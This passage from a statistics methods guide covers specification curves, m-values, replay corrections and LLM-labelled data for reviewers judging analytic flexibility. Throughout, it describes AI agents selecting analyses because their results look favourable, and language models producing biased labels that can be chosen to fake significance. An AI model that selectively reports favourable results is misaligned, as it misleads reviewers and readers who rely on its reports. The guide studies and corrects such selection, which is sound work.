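The method fails if the split leaks information. Students from the same class resemble each other, so the split should keep whole classes together. The held-out part also works only once. If the result disappoints and the agent tries again, the second test is no better than any other repeated test. With famous public datasets, the model may also have read published results from the records that the researchers held out.

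Splitting also reduces power. If the invented trial had held out half its students, the final test would have had 20 per group and about a 30% chance of detecting an effect of 0.47 standard deviations. A trial this small would do better to recruit new students.

### Building and reading a specification curve

A specification curve plots the results from many defensible analysis paths, sorted by size. To build one, the analyst:

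1. lists the defensible options for each choice, ideally before seeing any results
2. forms every combination and removes those that make no sense, giving the reason for each removal
3. runs all the remaining analyses
4. plots the estimates from smallest to largest, with their confidence intervals
5. marks below each estimate which options produced it

The reader first finds the reported estimate on the curve. If it sits at one end, the authors chose an unusually favourable set of analysis choices, whatever their reasons. The marks at the bottom then show which choices affect the estimate. If every large estimate comes from the three-minute rule, for example, the finding depends on that rule.

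The number of significant results on the curve is easy to misread. The 24 estimates in the invented log all come from the same 80 students, so they are not 24 independent pieces of evidence. An author can also pad a curve with trivial variations that are bound to agree. Shuffling the treatment labels helps here too, because it shows how many significant results would typically appear if the tutor had no effect.

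A common objection is that a curve mixes good and bad analyses. If ten analyses omit an essential control and two include it, the middle of the curve reflects the mistake. The analyses may also answer different questions. In *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing*, Sekeres argues that the set must be broad enough to include the important alternatives but narrow enough that every analysis concerns the same claim. Otherwise, passing or failing a check may not be evidence for or against the claim. The invented log has this problem because it includes confidence and hours of study, which don't measure learning. The authors should draw a separate curve for each outcome, and the one for quiz scores would have six estimates.

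Agents can produce specification curves cheaply, but they don't reliably choose the right analyses to include. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a researcher asked Claude Code to vary the main decisions in a study of how people label images when shown a model's uncertainty. Claude Code at first analyzed only overall effects, although the study's hypotheses concerned particular conditions. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports on agents that checked ten management papers against alternative analyses, for $28 to $96 per paper. It warns that agents can make mistakes, and that a result isn't necessarily wrong because it changes under a defensible alternative.

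A researcher can also select part of a curve. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. Depending on the version, language models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that agree and present them as a robustness check. A curve is therefore most convincing when the researcher published the list of analyses before running them.

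### Cheap search and editorial screening

Most economics papers report robustness checks, which repeat the main analysis with a few changes. Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres argued in an April 2026 working paper that these checks used to be persuasive partly because they took a lot of work. An author who had to spend days on each analysis could not try hundreds and show only the best.

Sekeres illustrates the problem with a simple model. A journal requires a fixed number of favourable checks, and the author chooses which ones to submit. Suppose the journal wants five, each analysis has a 5% chance of favouring a false claim and an 80% chance of favouring a true one, and the analyses are independent. The formula then gives:

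| Analyses the author can try | Chance that a false claim passes | Increase in the odds that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.3% | About 390-fold |
| 100 | 56% | 1.8-fold |
| 200 | 97% | 1.03-fold |

The five checks look the same to the editor in every row. Real analyses of one dataset overlap, so an author would need more attempts than the table shows, but agents can run them.

In *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, the blogger dyb summarizes the estimates in Fishman and Sekeres's working paper. An agent took 14 minutes to reproduce a paper's baseline result, while the fastest comparable human reanalysis took 40 hours, about 172 times as long. If checks are that much faster, a journal that now sees about 50 per paper would need about 7,000 to keep false discoveries at 5%. Fishman and Sekeres use this number to show that counting checks no longer works, not to propose that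 journals ask for 7,000. The number depends on one timing comparison and on data from 103 papers, all from the journals of one economics association. In their model, making authors disclose more results works better than lowering the p-value threshold.

One recommendation is for authors to commit to a machine-readable list of all reasonable analyses before running any of them. One agent drafts the list, another checks it, and a program runs only the analyses on it. This differs from ordinary preregistration because it covers all the reasonable analyses instead of one chosen test.

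Sekeres adds that an editor who has such a list can pick analyses from it at random. With the error rates above, one favourable result from a random pick multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 16, no matter how many analyses the author tried beforehand. This works only if the author couldn't shape the list after seeing results. For the invented manuscript, the log is a rough substitute for such a list, and an editor who picked one of its 24 analyses at random would have a 23 in 24 chance of getting a non-significant result.

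### When the search is spread across papers

Random audits don't help if the author searched for a claim as well as an analysis. If each false claim has probability q of passing, Sekeres calculates that at least one of J false claims passes with probability 1 − (1 − q)^J. Suppose a journal runs ten independent analyses of every claim and requires three to be significant. A false claim then has a 1.2% chance of passing, but if an author has 100 false claims to choose from, the chance that at least one passes is 69%.

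Large public health datasets make this easy. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, for instance, provides free data from interviews, physical examinations and blood tests on thousands of people. An author can pair one exposure, such as a vitamin level, with one condition, such as depression, have an agent write up the association from a template, and then repeat the process with a different pair to produce another paper.

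Suppose the data contain 40 exposures and 25 conditions, and no exposure is related to any condition. Of the 1,000 possible pairs, about 50 will be significant at 0.05. If each becomes a separate paper, every paper reports a single test, so no author sees a reason to correct for the other 999. A Bonferroni correction for all the pairs would require p to be 0.00005 or less. Honest authors could also produce these papers. If a different author tested each pair and only those with significant results published, each paper could have a complete log showing one analysis.

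*As AI Lowers the Cost of Research* points out that when a study took months, its existence was a sign that the author thought the question worth asking, and that papers that can be produced quickly no longer give this sign. A reviewer should ask why the author chose this exposure and this condition, and search for papers that apply the same template to the same survey. The survey runs in repeated rounds, so the reviewer can also ask for the same analysis on the rounds the author left out, and ask why the author left them out.

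## Rerunning the analysis to measure selection

A session log shows only the analyses an agent ran on one occasion. A reviewer who has the data can run agents again to investigate what other competent analysts would have found in it, and what the original agent would have reported if the data had come out differently.

### A fresh analysis of the same data

The cheapest option is to give a new agent the data and the claim, and let it choose how to test the claim. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) did this for 180 published studies in psychology, economics and political science. Claude Opus 4.7 received each paper, its data and a short statement of the main claim, but not the authors' code. It analysed each study five times, for at most $5 per run, and the researchers averaged the five effect sizes.

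The agent produced no usable effect size for 11 studies. In the other 169, it reached the original conclusion 80% of the time, but its effect size was within 0.05 of the original Cohen's d in only 24% of studies and within 0.2 in 50%. GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model GLM-5.1 came within 0.05 more often (34% and 31%) and reached the original conclusion about as often.

For some studies the original data were unavailable, so the agent used data from a later replication, which lowered the match rate. Human analysts had already reanalysed 82 of the studies, most of which had original data:

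| Compared with the published result | Agent | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion | 95% | 83% |
| Effect size within 0.05 | 40% | 28% |
| Effect size within 0.2 | 65% | 66% |

The agent's higher agreement doesn't show that it is the better analyst, because the humans were free to pursue their own analyses while the agent had instructions to test the claim using the paper. Its effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones but at only 0.11 with the human analysts', so it may have followed the paper too closely. Withholding the methods section, or everything except the abstract, barely changed the match rates, but the agent could still read the finding in the abstract. The models may also have seen these studies in training. Holtdirk and colleagues found no sign of direct copying, though they could not rule out subtler effects.

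A more basic problem is that the claims were all findings reported in the original papers, so an agent that confirmed everything would have scored 100%. The study doesn't measure how often the agent would reject a false claim. Disagreement is therefore more informative to a reviewer than agreement, because it points to particular choices to compare. Holtdirk and colleagues recommend the method as a first screen, but warn that authors could run it themselves and adjust a paper until it passes.

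### How the m-value works

Five runs can suggest that a result depends on the analysis, but measuring how unusual the result is takes a large set of analyses. The m-value, which Miao and colleagues introduced, measures how unusual a result is across defensible ways of analyzing the same data, whereas an ordinary p-value measures how unusual it would be across repeated datasets if the analysis stayed the same.

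Let t₀ be the reported result, such as an estimate or a z-statistic, and let T be the result of an analysis path drawn at random. Then:

m = 2 × the smaller of Pr(T ≤ t₀) and Pr(T ≥ t₀)

The two probabilities are the share of paths with results at or below the reported one and the share with results at or above it. Doubling the smaller share follows the convention for two-sided p-values. If 30 of 1,000 paths give a result at or above the reported one, m is 0.06.

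Anyone who reports an m-value has to declare which distribution they drew random paths from. If the reported analysis were a random draw from that distribution, every m-value between 0 and 1 would be equally likely, so about 5% of reports would have an m-value below 0.05.

Miao and colleagues build the distribution with a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap:

1. A language model writes personas with opposing beliefs about the question, plus a neutral one.
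2. Several agents work under each persona. They log every analysis they run, including those they would not report.
3. Another agent critiques and repairs the logged analyses, and a model from a different company rejects any that still have a major error.
4. The m-value of a reported result is twice its smaller tail share among the analyses that remain.

Twenty agents under each of three personas ran about 6,000 analyses of whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and 4,392 passed review. The whole set cost about $100 and can be reused for any claim about that question based on the same data.

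The 4,392 estimates varied widely, and 71% were negative. The middle 95% of z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one, depending on the choice of analysis. The middle 95% of effect sizes spanned 0.040. A reader of a typical paper would see only the confidence interval from a single analysis, which averaged 0.014 wide, so the range across analyses was 2.8 times as wide.

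Miao and colleagues then placed 897 analyses by 42 human teams in this distribution. Of these, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05 and 1.8% below 0.01, compared with the 5% and 1% that random draws would give. Among statistically significant human results, 40% had an m-value below 0.05. Significant results tend to lie far from the middle of any distribution, so this figure should be compared with the agents' own significant results, of which 16.7% had an m-value below 0.05. Miao and colleagues consider the gap consistent with substantial selective reporting by the human teams.

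### Other reasons for a small m-value

Selective reporting is a surprising explanation because the immigration project tried to remove every reason for it. The 42 teams also contributed about 21 analyses each, and people who want to show only their best result don't usually report so many. With so few teams, a handful that favoured unusual methods could account for much of the excess.

The comparison also treated humans and agents differently. Agents repaired the logged analyses before review, while the human results were included as the teams had reported them. Immigration levels vary only between countries and years, so an analyst who treats 150,000 respondents as independent will get a z-statistic that is far too large. This error puts an analysis in the tail even without selection. About a fifth of the human analyses also used types of model that the agents never tried.

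Even an analysis with no errors can have a small m-value, because the best analysis may be in the tail of the distribution of estimates. Suppose the question requires a control variable that lowers the estimate, and only 2 of 100 analysis paths include it. Those two will give the lowest estimates, with m-values of 0.02 and 0.04, even though they are the only correct ones. The review in Agentic Bootstrap removes analyses with major errors but gives the rest equal weight, whether they are excellent or barely acceptable.

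The distribution also depends on who builds it. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding an extremely anti-immigration persona could produce more negative estimates, which would make a previously extreme negative result look ordinary even though neither the data nor the reported analysis had changed. It depends on the reviewers too, since the statisticians who checked a sample of the agents' analyses often disagreed about which ones to pass.

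To test this, Miao and colleagues rebuilt the distribution with GPT-5.4 agents. The human results ranked very similarly under the two versions, and 93% of them fell on the same side of the m = 0.05 threshold in both. That is fairly reassuring, but 7% disagreement is not trivial when only 13.5% of results fall below the threshold. Personas also generate less variety than they used to, because newer models mostly ignore them.

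Anyone who reuses the published data should check the file first, because Gunsilius and colleagues found that some respondents in it were assigned to the wrong country. They rebuilt the file and got similar persona effects from both versions. They suspect that the mistake arose when the file was prepared for sharing, after the original analysis.

A large m-value doesn't prove that a finding is robust. In the immigration distribution, z-statistics of −4 and 2.5 both have m-values above 0.05, although they are significant in opposite directions. Readers therefore need the full range of results alongside the m-value. A small m-value is a good reason to ask authors to defend the choices that put their result in the tail, but it doesn't show that they searched for that result.

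The log of the invented manuscript contains 24 analyses, and the reported one has the highest t-statistic. One path in 24 gives a result at least that high, so m is 2/24, or 0.083. This is the smallest value 24 paths can yield, so even the most blatant selection from this log could not bring m below 0.05. That would take at least 41 paths.

The log is a poor reference distribution because all its analyses come from one agent in one session, the agent had seen some results before it chose what to run next, and some of the analyses don't concern learning. With only the six analyses of quiz scores, m would be 2/6, or 0.33. To get a useful m-value, the reviewer would have to run new agents on the students' data, fixing the quiz score as the outcome and giving the agents different expectations about whether the tutor works.

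### Deriving the replay correction

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a replay correction meant to measure how much evidence a selected p-value provides, which the m-value can't do. It reruns the same agent with the same prompt on different data, to see whether the agent's choice depends on how the result looks.

Suppose an analysis has a true null hypothesis and a valid test. Across all possible datasets, the probability that its p-value is at or below some number u is then exactly u. But readers see the analysis only when the agent chooses it, so they need the probability of such a p-value among the datasets on which the agent makes that choice. Bayes' rule gives it:

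Pr(p ≤ u, given that the agent chooses the analysis) = Pr(p ≤ u) × Pr(agent chooses it, given p ≤ u) / Pr(agent chooses it)

The first term on the right is u. The rest is the selection multiplier, written λ. Setting u to the reported p-value gives the correction:

corrected p = λ × p

If the agent would have chosen the analysis whatever the result, λ is 1 and the p-value needs no correction. If a favourable result doubles the chance that the agent chooses the analysis, the corrected p-value is twice the original.

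Even a mild preference for small p-values makes reported p-values too small. For example, an agent with two analyses might pick the first with probability 1 − p, where p is the first one's p-value. When there is no effect, it picks the first analysis 50% of the time, but 97.5% of the time when p is 0.05 or less. Dividing 97.5% by 50% gives a multiplier of 1.95, so a p-value of 0.05 reported from the first analysis should be 0.0975.

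Unlike a Bonferroni correction, the replay correction doesn't depend on the number of tests. An agent could run 300 tests and still have a multiplier of 1 if it would have reported the same analysis anyway.

### Replaying the agent on subsamples

To estimate the multiplier, someone has to watch the agent choose on other datasets. New data are rarely available, so the method uses random subsamples of the original data:

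1. Run the agent on the full data, and save its p-value and the code for its chosen analysis.
2. Draw many subsamples and run the saved code on each. A subsample is favourable if its p-value is at or below the original one.
3. Reset the agent and run it, with the original prompt, on some favourable subsamples and some of the others.
4. Record how often it chooses the original analysis in each group. Call these rates a₁ for favourable subsamples and a₀ for the rest.
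5. Calculate λ = a₁ / (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀).

The denominator in step 5 is the overall chance of choosing the analysis. It gives favourable datasets a weight of p, because that is how often they would occur if there were no effect. A simple average over the replays would overweight favourable datasets, because the researchers deliberately run more of them than would occur by chance.

Step 2 is quick because it only runs code, but step 3 takes much longer. In experiments by Gunsilius and colleagues, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the computer took to run it.

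The subsamples have to look like real datasets. Drawing the same person twice would create duplicates that an agent might notice and react to, so the method draws without replacement. In early trials, agents noticed that the codebook gave the wrong sample size and spent time trying to explain it, so the researchers now change the sample sizes in the codebook too. Each subsample should be a small part of the data, because a large one would share the features of the full dataset that led the agent to this analysis.

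Two runs match if they use the same statistical model, population and outcome, and test the same null hypothesis. Each replayed agent commits to a description of its own analysis before it sees the original analysis and compares the two.

### What the correction assumes

The most demanding condition is stability, which requires the multiplier on small subsamples to be at least as large as the multiplier on the full data, apart from an error that disappears as the data grow. Suppose a programme has no effect on employment but a modest effect on debt, which can be detected in a sample of 2,000 people but not in one of 200. On the full data, the agent might report the employment result only when it looks better than the debt result. On the subsamples, where the debt effect can't be detected, the agent's decision to report employment could depend less on the employment result, and the correction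 would then be too small. More replays would not help, because they would only estimate the wrong multiplier more precisely.

The method has other conditions:

- The agent must choose the analysis reasonably often. A prompt such as "find me something interesting" may lead to a different analysis on nearly every run.
- The data must consist of independent units. Researchers can keep all the respondents in a country together, but the method doesn't cover time series or data in which neighbouring places affect each other.
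- The agent's code must be correct, and it must describe its analysis accurately.
- The agent must not try several standard errors for the same analysis and keep the smallest.
- Nobody may change the prompt in response to the data.

A single researcher can easily break the last condition. Suppose someone reads 24 results, likes one, and then prompts the AI to run exactly the analysis that produced it. Every replay will run that same analysis, so the multiplier will be 1 and the p-value will go uncorrected. A reviewer who receives a replay-corrected p-value therefore still needs the full history of prompts.

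### How well it works in simulations

Gunsilius and colleagues first tried the correction on a simple computer rule instead of an agent. The rule took six independent tests of effects that didn't exist and reported the smallest p-value 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. This gives a false positive about 22% of the time. With 100 replays in each group, the correction reduced this rate to 4.2%, and it gave the same verdict as the exact answer in 98% of 400 datasets.

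They then tested GPT-6-Luna on the simulated employment trials and on data from three published studies with shuffled or imaginary treatments. A corrected result counts as significant here only if the upper 95% limit for the corrected p-value is below 0.05. This limit allows for the limited number of replays.

| Data | Agent's p-value significant | Test fixed in advance significant | Significant after correction |
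|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trial, no effect | 98.0% | 5% expected | 5.1% |
| Published studies, no effect | 97.1% | 5% expected | 5.9% |
| Simulated trial, employment up 6.2 points | 100% | 78.8% | 49.5% |
| Simulated trial, employment up 9.6 points | 100% | 99.0% | 87.9% |

The correction makes significance informative again, because corrected results were significant far more often when the programme worked than when it didn't. With the smaller effect, none of the agent's 12 findings about outcomes the programme didn't change remained significant after the correction.

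The correction reduces statistical power. About half of the datasets with the smaller effect gave no significant result after correction, whereas a plan fixed in advance would have missed the effect in only a fifth. The correction can also fail to give an answer. In the simulated trials with no effect, the agent returned to its original analysis on only 10% of favourable subsamples and 0.3% of the others. In 19 of 99 datasets, it never did so in 640 replays. The method then sets the p-value to 1, which is cautious but uninformative and helps to explain the low rate of false positives.

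Another experiment tested whether the correction can distinguish honest from selective ways of reaching the same number. The researchers gave GPT-6-Luna a menu of 108 regressions on the immigration data and one of three rules for choosing among them. On the full data, all three rules led to the same regression, with p = 0.026. Because the researchers knew the rules, they could also calculate the exact correction.

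| Rule | Chosen on favourable subsamples | Chosen on the others | Multiplier | Corrected p | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always report this regression | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Report the most negative of the 108 | 16% | 12% | 1.38 | 0.035 | 0.038 |
| Report this one if negative and significant, otherwise the most negative alternative | 99% | 4.5% | 14.31 | 0.366 | 0.350 |

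A referee who saw only the final regression could not have told the three rules apart. Searching all 108 regressions led to only a small correction, probably because the regressions overlap. A subsample that favours one would then also favour the others, so a good result in one regression would do little to raise its chance of being selected.

### Two applications to published data

The researchers first applied the method to GPT-6-Luna's policy brief on immigration. The agent reported that support for helping the unemployed was 4.6 points lower, on a 100-point scale, where the immigrant share was 10 percentage points higher (p = 0.0123). The researchers replayed the agent on random sets of 16 of the 46 countries. It chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 others, so the multiplier was 2.42 and the corrected p-value was 0.030. Its upper limit was also below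 0.05, so the finding remained significant even though the agent had clearly selected it.

The second application used Card and Krueger's survey of fast-food restaurants. GPT-6-Luna reported that New Jersey's minimum-wage rise increased employment by 2.97 full-time-equivalent workers per restaurant (p = 0.025). It returned to this analysis on 12.6% of favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others. Multiplying the p-value by 1.72 gave a corrected value of 0.043, with an upper limit of 0.052, so the result no longer passed the stricter test. GPT-6.1-Sol's p-value on the same data rose from 0.027 to 0.053, a much smaller increase than under that agent's own correction.

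Both applications depart from the theory's assumption that each subsample is a tiny fraction of a large dataset. The subsamples contain 16 of 46 countries (35%) and 150 of 410 restaurants (37%). The correction applies only to the p-value. The estimate of 2.97 workers is still the one the agent selected, so it is probably too high.

### Choosing between the two methods

Gunsilius and colleagues also calculated an m-value for the immigration brief. They collected 811 analyses from 60 sessions of GPT-6-Luna, and just under 12% had a z-statistic at least as negative as the reported one, so m was 0.23. The result was ordinary among the analyses that agents tried, yet the agent was more than twice as likely to choose it when it looked strong. Both findings can be true because an agent can select heavily among analyses that mostly point the same way.

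The m-value is better when a reviewer wants to know how much a finding depends on the analysis. It needs only the question and the data, so it works for papers written by people as well as by agents. The replay correction is for papers where an agent chose the analysis under a prompt that nobody revised after seeing results. It requires the same model, prompt and files, so it becomes impossible once the provider withdraws the model.

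Suppose the researchers behind the invented manuscript replay their agent. It chooses the reported analysis on 60% of favourable subsamples and 30% of the time overall, with the weights from step 5. The multiplier is 0.60/0.30, or 2, so the p-value rises from 0.041 to 0.082.

The trial is too small for this number to be reliable. A tenth of the data would be eight students, and the one student whom the three-minute rule removed would appear in only a tenth of such subsamples. In the rest, the agent would have nobody to exclude and little reason to write the rule. Its choice would therefore depend heavily on sample size, so the stability condition is hard to believe. The result for all 80 students is still the better one to report.

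### Trying to refute the claim

Rerunning the analysis on the same data can show that a result is fragile, but it can't correct a fault in the data. If the students who used the tutor also studied longer, every rerun that ignores study time will show a benefit.

Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that agents should spend their effort trying to break a claim. Failed tests quickly expose an agent's mistakes in software, but when it analyses a dataset, further analysis mostly adds plausible explanations that only new measurements can rule out. Fa and Culjak would therefore treat an agent's findings as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them. They want each paper to include its best attempt at refuting itself, and they want journals to require a runnable analysis so that reviewers can set their own agents to attack the main claim. Few authors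 had time for this before, but an agent can attack an analysis with as little effort as it needs to produce one.

Their example uses the US national health survey from 2017–2018. One agent had to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and another had to find no relationship. Both succeeded with defensible methods. The first found that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for each additional 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood (p = 0.0006), and the second found no significant association (p = 0.855).

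The two results conflict less than the p-values suggest. In the same units, the second agent's estimate is +0.005 points, with a 95% interval from −0.050 to 0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent had found a less precise analysis but had not shown that there was no association. The association is also tiny on a depression scale that runs from 0 to 27.

Both the proposal and the example have this weakness, because an agent trying to make a claim fail has as much freedom as one looking for support. If an effect is real and each test has 80% power, ten independent tests will produce at least one non-significant result 89% of the time. A reviewer who uses an agent this way should decide beforehand which checks would count against the claim and ask for all the results.

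A system called POPPER addresses part of the problem. It designs a sequence of tests that could disprove a hypothesis and combines their results to limit how often it accepts a false one. Fa and Culjak report that it performed about as well as bioinformaticians with doctoral-level training, in much less time. But it runs its tests on existing databases, so it doesn't supply the new experiments they ask for.

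They expect automated laboratories to close this gap by letting agents run experiments as well as design them. That is plausible in chemistry or cell biology, but much less so for immigration policy or schools. An agent could design a useful trial for the invented manuscript in a few minutes, but someone would still have to recruit the students. The comparison group would spend as long on ordinary practice questions as the other students spend with the tutor. If the original gain came only from extra study time, the two groups should score about the same.

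## Checking results that rest on data labelled by a language model

The checks so far take the data as given, but in many studies a language model produces part of the data, for example by deciding which tweets are rude or which written answers are correct. The researcher then runs an ordinary statistical test on the labels. Before the analysis starts, the researcher must also choose the model, the prompt wording, the definition of each label, the answer format (such as whether the model labels texts one at a time or in batches), and sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Each combination of these choices is a configuration, and different configurations can turn the same texts into different datasets. Choosing a configuration because of the result it gives is another form of p-hacking.

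### How accurate labels can give a wrong answer

Suppose that in a second, larger trial, 1,000 students use an AI tutor and 1,000 do not. Each student writes one answer, and a language model marks it correct or wrong. The tutor does not improve students' understanding, but its users pick up its vocabulary, and the model marks some of their wrong answers as correct because they contain that vocabulary.

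| | Tutor group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct answers | 500 | 500 |
| Wrong answers marked correct | 100 | 0 |
| Correct answers marked wrong | 0 | 100 |
| Answers marked correct | 600 | 400 |

The model marks 90% of the answers correctly in each group, yet the tutor appears to raise the success rate by 20 percentage points (95% interval 16 to 24). The same errors can also reverse an effect. If 450 students in the tutor group and 550 in the comparison group had actually answered correctly, the tutor would appear to raise the success rate by 10 points when it had lowered it by 10.

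Errors unrelated to the group distort the comparison less. If the model misjudged 10% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones in both groups, a real difference of 10 percentage points would shrink to 8 but keep its direction.

Checking the overall pass rate would not reveal the errors in the table, because the model passes 1,000 of the 2,000 students, which is the true number. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) derives the general rule for two groups of equal size. If the labels are too generous by δ/2 in one group and too harsh by δ/2 in the other, the errors average zero, but the estimated difference between the groups is off by δ. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) explains that a larger sample leaves this bias unchanged but shrinks the standard error, so the wrong estimate looks more certain.

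*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) uses 10,000 simulated patient records to show that a less accurate labeller can distort an estimate less than a more accurate one. The true effect of a drug on side effects was 1.0. A labeller with 85% accuracy and random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. Two labellers with about 94% accuracy, whose errors depended on who had taken the drug, gave 0.37 and 1.43. Yang and Wang also had eight models score the essays from a real literacy trial. The estimated benefit ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from human scores. In a study of Russian television news, labels from two of the eight models reversed the original finding.

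A language model's labelling errors can depend on who a text is about. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested three models on texts about people who shared a name with a public figure. When the text left out a fact, the models sometimes supplied it from memory. Of these labels, 98.6% were true of the famous person and none had support in the text. Hiding the names removed the problem but had side effects when the task was to label gender.

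### How often the conclusions change

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often model labels lead to a different conclusion than human labels do. They collected 37 labelling tasks from social science datasets and had 18 models do each task with several prompts. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones, and counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

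| Source of labels | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall rate gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a significant effect in the human labels. Larger models missed and reversed fewer effects than the smallest one, but they produced about as many false positives. Random labels produced far fewer false positives, which suggests that the models' errors often differed between the groups being compared.

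False positives were most common near the significance threshold. When the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, nearly 70% of the tests on model labels came out significant. This is partly due to the threshold itself, since a change from 0.06 to 0.04 counts as a wrong conclusion. But errors were also common far from 0.05, so even a very small p-value doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion.

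Someone looking for a particular result could get many more false positives by choosing among configurations. For 94% of the hypotheses with no significant effect in the human labels, at least one configuration produced a significant effect. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%.

These rates come from models such as GPT-4o that are well out of date, and a reviewer shouldn't apply them to current ones. But newer models can still go wrong. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, tested ten configurations of five models, including GPT-5.5, on tweets by US legislators. The human labels showed less incivility from Republicans than from Democrats, while all ten configurations showed the opposite, eight of them with statistical significance. In two other datasets, on political threats and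 campaign adverts, the best models came close to the human result.

The human labels may themselves be wrong. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and gave 13 models the same instructions. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the seven studies with the more reliable labels, agreement among the three humans was 0.61, and agreement between the humans and each model except the oldest was between 0.47 and 0.64. Models also tended to disagree with the humans on the texts where the humans disagreed with one another. Rewriting one vague set of labelling rules raised agreement among the humans from 0.27 to 0.64.

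This is good evidence that recent models label about as consistently as careful people without special training in the task. It doesn't show that the models' errors are unrelated to the variable of interest, because two labellers can agree equally often with a third and still bias an estimate in opposite directions.

### Correcting the estimate with human labels

The usual remedy is to have people label a random sample of the texts, and to use the sample to estimate the model's errors. With labels coded as 1 and 0, the simplest version for each group is:

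corrected rate = model's rate − average of (model's label − human label) in the sample

Suppose people mark 100 random answers from each group in the larger invented trial and find errors in the same proportions as in the table. The average error is +0.10 in the tutor group and −0.10 in the comparison group, so both corrected rates are 50% and the difference is zero. The 95% interval extends about 9 points either side of the estimate. It would extend about 14 points using only the 200 human labels, so adding the model's labels makes the estimate more precise.

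Adding a language model's labels and correcting for their errors gives a narrower interval than human labels alone only if the model's errors vary less than the outcome itself. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera got an interval 0.25 wide using only human labels for 10% of the tweets. When they added labels from a single model configuration and corrected for its errors, the interval widened to 0.30 with the best configuration and 0.46 with the worst, which had mislabelled 48% of the tweets. Combining three models brought the width back to about 0.25.

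Baumann and colleagues also found human labels hard to beat. Using 100 human labels alone gave a false-positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30 to 38% for analyses that used uncorrected model labels. Two correction methods, design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference, also reduced false positives, but their rate of missed real effects was up to 60 percentage points higher than that of an uncorrected mixture of human and model labels. Using 1,000 human labels alone gave an overall error rate of about 20%.

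The texts that people label have to be a random sample, with known chances of selection. If researchers label only the easiest or most recent texts, the correction will be wrong. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests that experts label 5 to 10% of the texts, but the number of human labels matters more than the percentage. Free software does the calculations, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists a Python package, ppi_py, and an R package, dsl. The methods can give different results. In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025), design-based supervised learning did worse on one dataset than using the expert labels alone, at every sample size, and the researchers could not identify why.

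Some texts have no clearly right label. Nakamura and colleagues propose counting all the ambiguous texts first as negative and then as positive. If 550 of 1,000 answers are clearly correct and 100 are ambiguous, the true share of correct answers lies between 55% and 65%.

### Preregistering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Ordinary preregistration is weak when a language model labels the data, for the same reason it is weak with public datasets. The model is already available, so a researcher can try fifty prompts privately, find one that gives the desired result, and then register that prompt.

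Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest a way around this:

1. Develop the prompts and analysis on current models.
2. Register them, with rules for which future models will qualify.
3. Wait for the first qualifying model to come out.
4. Run the registered analysis on that model and report the result.

The rules for choosing a model must let an outsider decide whether any new model qualifies. They can name model families and set limits on price, benchmark scores or the share of unusable answers. The plan also states when to give up on a model and move to the next.

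Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, were written by AI. In the other, they judged which day had fewer calories in 100 pairs of consecutive days from food diaries. The researchers tried 11 configurations on 20 models. Fourteen of the models were released before the researchers registered their study plan in March 2026, and six were released after. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model using it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

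Most hacks failed on the next model (17 of 23 in the review task and 32 of 44 in the diary task). In the registered test, 6 of the 7 configurations that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20, the first qualifying release. When the researchers added real effects to the diary data, the next model detected them about as often as a repeat run of the original model did.

The diary result is weaker than it looks because the 53% threshold is so low. A model that guessed at random would reach it about 31% of the time, so about 69% of hacks would fail on the next model by chance, and 73% did. A one-sided test at the 0.05 level requires 59%, which only two diary results reached, both from one Gemini model. The review task provides stronger evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 11 to 13% of the reviews as AI-written when it received them in batches of ten, and the next model to give usable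 answers labelled none as AI-written.

The main drawback is the wait for a qualifying model, though the median wait was only about ten days. A researcher could also register many configurations and publish the one that succeeds. If each has an independent 27% chance of carrying over, five registrations give a 79% chance that at least one does. Registries can make this harder by blocking near-duplicates and making plans public after a delay.

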